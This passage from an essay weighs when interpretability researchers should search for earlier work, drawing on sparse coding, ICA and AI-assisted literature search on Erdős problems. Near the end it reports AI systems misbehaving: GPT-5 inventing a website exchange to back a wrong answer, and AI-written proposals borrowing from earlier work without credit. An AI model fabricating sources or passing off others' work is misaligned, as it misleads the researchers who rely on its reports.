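But Merton's argument about several teams applies to unsolved problems. He had no objection to an information service that kept scientists from unknowingly repeating finished work. His own subject, multiple discoveries, also shows how repetition can hold back an idea. He wrote that people had been pointing out such discoveries for at least a century and a half, and the idea had hardly developed in that time.

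The rediscoveries most worth preventing are those where the earlier work would have changed what the researchers did next. The earlier work might contain, for example, a control that exposes a misleading score or a proof that the data cannot settle the question. Repeating a name or an analogy usually does much less harm. A comment in *What are some ideas that LessWrong has reinvented* makes a similar distinction. A student who thinks superposition was invented on the forums does no real harm, and only people doing active research or outreach need to worry. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that even a harmless reframing should mention the older version, so that readers who know that version can judge whether the new one is worth their time.

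### When a search pays

A simple rule is to search if

p × W > C

where p is the chance that the search finds a usable earlier result, W is the work that the result would save, and C is the cost of searching. The chance p depends both on whether such a result exists and on whether the search would find it.

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher is planning a study of whether SAE features depend on the seed. There is a 20% chance that another field already has a usable result. If it exists, a day of searching would find it half the time, and finding it would save 15 days of work. The search therefore saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 15 = 1.5 days on average and takes one, so it is worth doing. If it turns up nothing, the chance that a usable result exists falls to 11%. If a second day of searching would find an existing result 40% of the time, it would save only 0.67 days on average, so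 the researcher should stop searching and start the study.

For an experiment that takes two days, even the first day of searching takes more time than it saves on average, so it is quicker to run the experiment. When other people will rely on the outcome, W should include their time too. If a missed result would waste 60 days of work in total, the second day of searching saves 2.7 days on average. Researchers should therefore search longer before releasing a metric or a public collection of SAEs than before running a pilot study.

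The hardest number to estimate is the chance that an earlier result exists. *How common is independent discovery?* points out that famous lists of multiple discoveries don't help much, because they show only that such discoveries can happen. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) studied over 40 million articles more systematically in *Is Science Inevitable?*, counting papers as multiple discoveries if they independently displaced the same older reference in later citations. Their results support Merton's view that discoveries depend more on historical context than on individual genius, but the number of discoverers had a longer tail than his statistical model predicts. But two papers can displace the same reference without making the same discovery, and an average over all of science is a poor guide to one question about SAEs.

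A better clue that earlier work exists is that the question still makes sense without any mention of language models. Anyone who uses a randomly initialized algorithm has reason to care whether it gives the same answer when run twice, so somebody outside interpretability has probably studied that. Only interpretability researchers would ask which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B add the token "John".

### Remedies and their weak points

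The easiest remedy is for researchers to restate the problem without their field's jargon before searching. In optimisation research, unfamiliar names have hidden duplicate methods for years. *The importance of using standard terminology in research papers* mentions black hole optimisation, which is a special case of the older particle swarm optimisation. But a restatement can also lose important details, such as the fact that an SAE only approximates the activations, so a theorem about exact sparse codes may not apply to it.

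Researchers can also run the older field's method as a baseline, as Cunningham and colleagues did with PCA and ICA. This can reveal that a seemingly new problem is already known. For example, in 2024 Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey described "feature suppression", in which SAEs underestimate the strength of features. Klindt and colleagues identify this as the shrinkage caused by absolute-value penalties, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani described in 1996.

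For one feature with a true strength of 1, the SAE's estimate f minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Statisticians already had an alternative called hard thresholding, which sets small values to zero and leaves large ones unchanged, so a strength of 1 stays at 1. JumpReLU SAEs, introduced in 2024, use essentially this rule. Comparing an SAE with hard thresholding would have revealed the shrinkage immediately, but researchers needed to know about hard thresholding to make the comparison.

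Researchers can avoid that difficulty by asking someone from the older field. Klindt and colleagues thank Aapo Hyvärinen, Bruno Olshausen and the compressed sensing researcher Richard Baraniuk, among others, for feedback and pointers. Asking before running the experiments makes sense because a pointer can still save work then. But experts have limited time, and the researcher must first guess which field to ask.

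Shared meetings make such conversations more likely. Potts (2025) wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* as a discussion paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised that August for academic and industry researchers. But organisers tend to invite people they already know.

Reviews can reach people who never attend events. Klindt and colleagues' paper has a table of 12 earlier studies, starting in 1989, when Helge Ritter and Teuvo Kohonen extracted concepts from statistics on which words occur together. They also note that Timo Honkela's group was applying ICA to words by 2003, two decades before Cunningham's comparison. However, even a careful review can miss a precedent that answers a different question. The table covers attempts to find interpretable codes and includes nothing on repeating an analysis with different starting values.

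### One search, step by step

Suppose a researcher in 2023 notices that SAE features change with the seed. Searching for those words would lead mostly to other work on SAEs, so each local term has to go. An SAE takes a table of activations, X, and approximates it as a product:

X ≈ DA

The columns of D are the dictionary elements, and A holds their strengths, most of which are zero. The question is then whether X determines D and A uniquely, apart from the order and scale of the elements.

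This is nearly the title of a 2006 paper by Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein, *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries, and a practical way to retrieve them*. Klindt and colleagues make the same connection, noting that SAE features vary across models "despite theory" and citing this paper along with Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. Alignment researchers could also find the paper through citations, since the same three researchers created K-SVD, which Sanjeev Arora's group used to find word senses.

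The theorems give the researcher conditions to check, one of which is that the data must contain enough different combinations of features. If every photograph of a dog is also a night scene, with both features at the same strength, a single direction for "dog at night" describes the data as well as two separate directions, and more sparsely. Adding photographs of dogs in daylight could separate the features, but training the SAE with more seeds would not.

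Asking about uniqueness would probably not lead to Icasso, which was the more useful precedent. Himberg and Hyvärinen described it as software for investigating the "reliability" of ICA estimates. To find it, a researcher needs to ask about the algorithm instead of the data, specifically which components to trust when a method starts from random values and gives different ones each time. The same question also leads to work in genetics. In 2004 Jean-Philippe Brunet and colleagues repeatedly ran non-negative matrix factorisation, a relative of sparse coding, on gene activity data and recorded how often each pair of samples ended up in the same group.

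| Wording of the question | Earlier work it points to | What the researcher gains |
|---|---|---|
| Do SAE features change with the seed? | Other work on SAEs | Little, if nobody has tested it yet |
| When is a sparse factorisation unique? | Aharon and colleagues, 2006; Hillar and Sommer, 2011 | Conditions on the dictionary and the data |
| Which components reappear when a randomly started method runs again? | Icasso, 2003; Brunet and colleagues, 2004 | A procedure and a stability score |

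The right wording is much easier to choose with hindsight. In 2023 the researcher would not have known whether the data or the algorithm was the cause, and would have had to try both questions, probably along with others that turned up nothing useful.

### Theories that join the fields

A shared theory would save researchers from translating each problem from scratch. Klindt and colleagues' combination of identifiability theory and sparse coding is one attempt, but the two parts do not fit together perfectly yet. The identifiability theorem assumes as many neurons as factors, which rules out superposition. Such theorems also often assume that most factors are active at once, while sparse coding requires most to be inactive. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. For now, their theory is more useful for finding relevant literatures than for guaranteeing that the whole procedure works.

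In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Klindt, Shruti Joshi and others ask researchers to state exactly what they want to learn and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the task. A simple classifier works equally well if someone rotates all the features. For steering, it may be enough to separate the group of directions for one concept from the rest, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual directions. Some unstable SAE features occupied a similar region in every run, so they might be good enough for steering.

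In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, an experiment may show that changing one set of components changes the output, while the text calls that set "the circuit", which implies that no other set could do the same job. The count depends on how readers understand verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of ambiguous language than of false findings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) calls for researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and draws on econometrics, where researchers have long argued about such assumptions.

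The joint proposals face a practical objection. Neel Nanda and colleagues prefer to pick a measurable task that would help with safety and judge methods by their performance on it. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues are right about generalisation, but a team that needs a monitor for next month's model may reasonably test the monitor on new data and leave the theory for later.

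Hu and colleagues offer five principles from neuroscience, and alignment researchers could use one of their examples directly. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. In a 2016 study, this activity recovered quickly after researchers briefly silenced one side but not after they silenced both, so each side could restore the other. The six neurons that determine the word after "an" in Llama 3.1 8B compensate for one another in a similar way, so someone who knew the mouse experiment would have had a reason to remove components together as well as one at a time.

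None of these proposals comes with a test of whether people who follow it find earlier work sooner.

### What machines can find

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson showed that combining two literatures can lead to a discovery that neither contains. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off circulation to the fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson connected these findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that the oil helped patients with the primary form of the condition.

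Later researchers automated Swanson's method, which looks for an intermediate term, such as blood viscosity, that appears in both literatures. The method works less well when the fields use different words. A program would not connect a paper about "seeds" with one about "initial conditions" unless someone had specified that the terms were related. The method can also produce too many leads. If a topic is linked to 200 intermediate terms, and each of those is linked to 500 other topics, researchers would have up to 100,000 connections to consider.

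Language models can find earlier results even when they are worded differently. The best evidence comes from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved or forgotten. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe asking GPT-5 to search for published solutions to every problem listed as open on Bloom's website. It found solutions to 10 and substantial partial progress on 10 others.

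Some of these would have been very hard to find by keyword search. The solution to problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that dealt with a broader class of functions and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. Another solution was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

The same collection has an example that more closely resembles the gap between research communities. For use in statistics, Nikita Zhivotovskiy and colleagues had proved that a small set of points can stand in for a much larger region. For every point in the region, some point in the set has coordinates at least 1/32 as large. Given the theorem and a paragraph of context, GPT-5 pointed to a 2000 paper on optimisation, where similar sets are called "approximate Pareto sets". The link looked like a mistake at first, but it was real, and it led the mathematicians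 to extend their theorem.

Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly through literature search. Bloom and Terence Tao also began posting searches that found nothing. Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. A failed search is stronger evidence if the tool usually finds solutions that exist. In the invented example above, a failed search lowers the chance of an earlier result from 20% to 11% if the tool finds half of such results, and to 5% if it finds 80%.

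Interpretability has nothing quite like Bloom's list. The nearest equivalent is the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, but many of its problems are broad research directions, which are harder to look up than a precise mathematical question. Restating some of them as precisely as Bloom's problems would help both people and machines find earlier results.

### What they miss

Judging whether an AI system's answer is new has proved harder than checking whether it is right. Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). After filtering, 200 answers could be clearly graded.

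| Result | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a misread or badly worded problem | 50 |
| Correct, and the agent found the solution in the literature | 5 |
| Correct, but people later found an earlier solution | 3 |
| Correct and apparently new, at least in part | 5 |

The human experts spent the most time and effort working out whether the 63 correct answers addressed the intended problem and were already in the literature. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but further searching and private consultation with outside experts reduced the number to five, which is good evidence for asking people as well as machines. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that mathematicians had also found the remaining five but thought them too minor to publish. One of the other problems had already been solved in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper,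 whose authors apparently didn't know they had solved it.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a public wiki that tracks AI work on Erdős problems. AI systems had solved or made progress on 57 problems with little human involvement and no comparable earlier work identified. For another 24, someone later found comparable earlier work. That is about 30% of the 81, and the share will rise if people find precedents for any of the 57. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) is a collection meant to contain only open problems, and it used AI agents to check each problem's status. It still had to remove one problem from an earlier version because the answer was already in the literature.

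Evidence from machine learning itself is scarcer but no more encouraging. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi, a co-author of *SPINE*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals and papers written by AI. The experts concluded that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without credit. The same year, Joeran Beel and colleagues evaluated the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI that runs and writes up its own experiments. The system often classed established ideas as new, including a standard way of splitting training data into small batches.

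An AI system can copy earlier work without looking it up, because it may have seen that work in training. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They checked their agent's reasoning for signs that it had taken the three rediscovered solutions directly from the literature and found none, but they could not rule out that it had learned them in training. A computer-checked proof cannot rule this out either, because it shows only that a result is correct. In interpretability, the missing credit may matter less than the missing context, since a model might reproduce a method from an old paper but leave out the control that the paper said it needed.

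Invented sources are a smaller problem when the task is to find a document that someone can open. Sawhney and Sellke saw none in their searches. But when two other researchers asked GPT-5 to solve a problem about error-correcting codes, it supported a wrong answer by inventing an exchange on a website in which one of them had asked the question and received that answer.

Even if an AI system can find earlier work with little effort, a researcher still has to check the results. Suppose a search for work on seed dependence returns 20 candidates, each of which takes an hour to check. Checking them all would take 2.5 working days. In the earlier example, a usable result existed 20% of the time and saved 15 days, so a system that found it 80% of the time would save 2.4 days on average, slightly less than the time spent checking. The researcher should check the most promising candidates first and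 be prepared to stop before checking them all.

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so how they search for earlier work matters too. An agent that looks only for "SAE seed stability" will mostly find recent papers on SAEs. Developers could have agents search for several restatements of a problem before starting an experiment, and save the queries along with the results. A reviewer could then see, for example, that an agent had searched for sparse dictionaries but never for the reliability of ICA.
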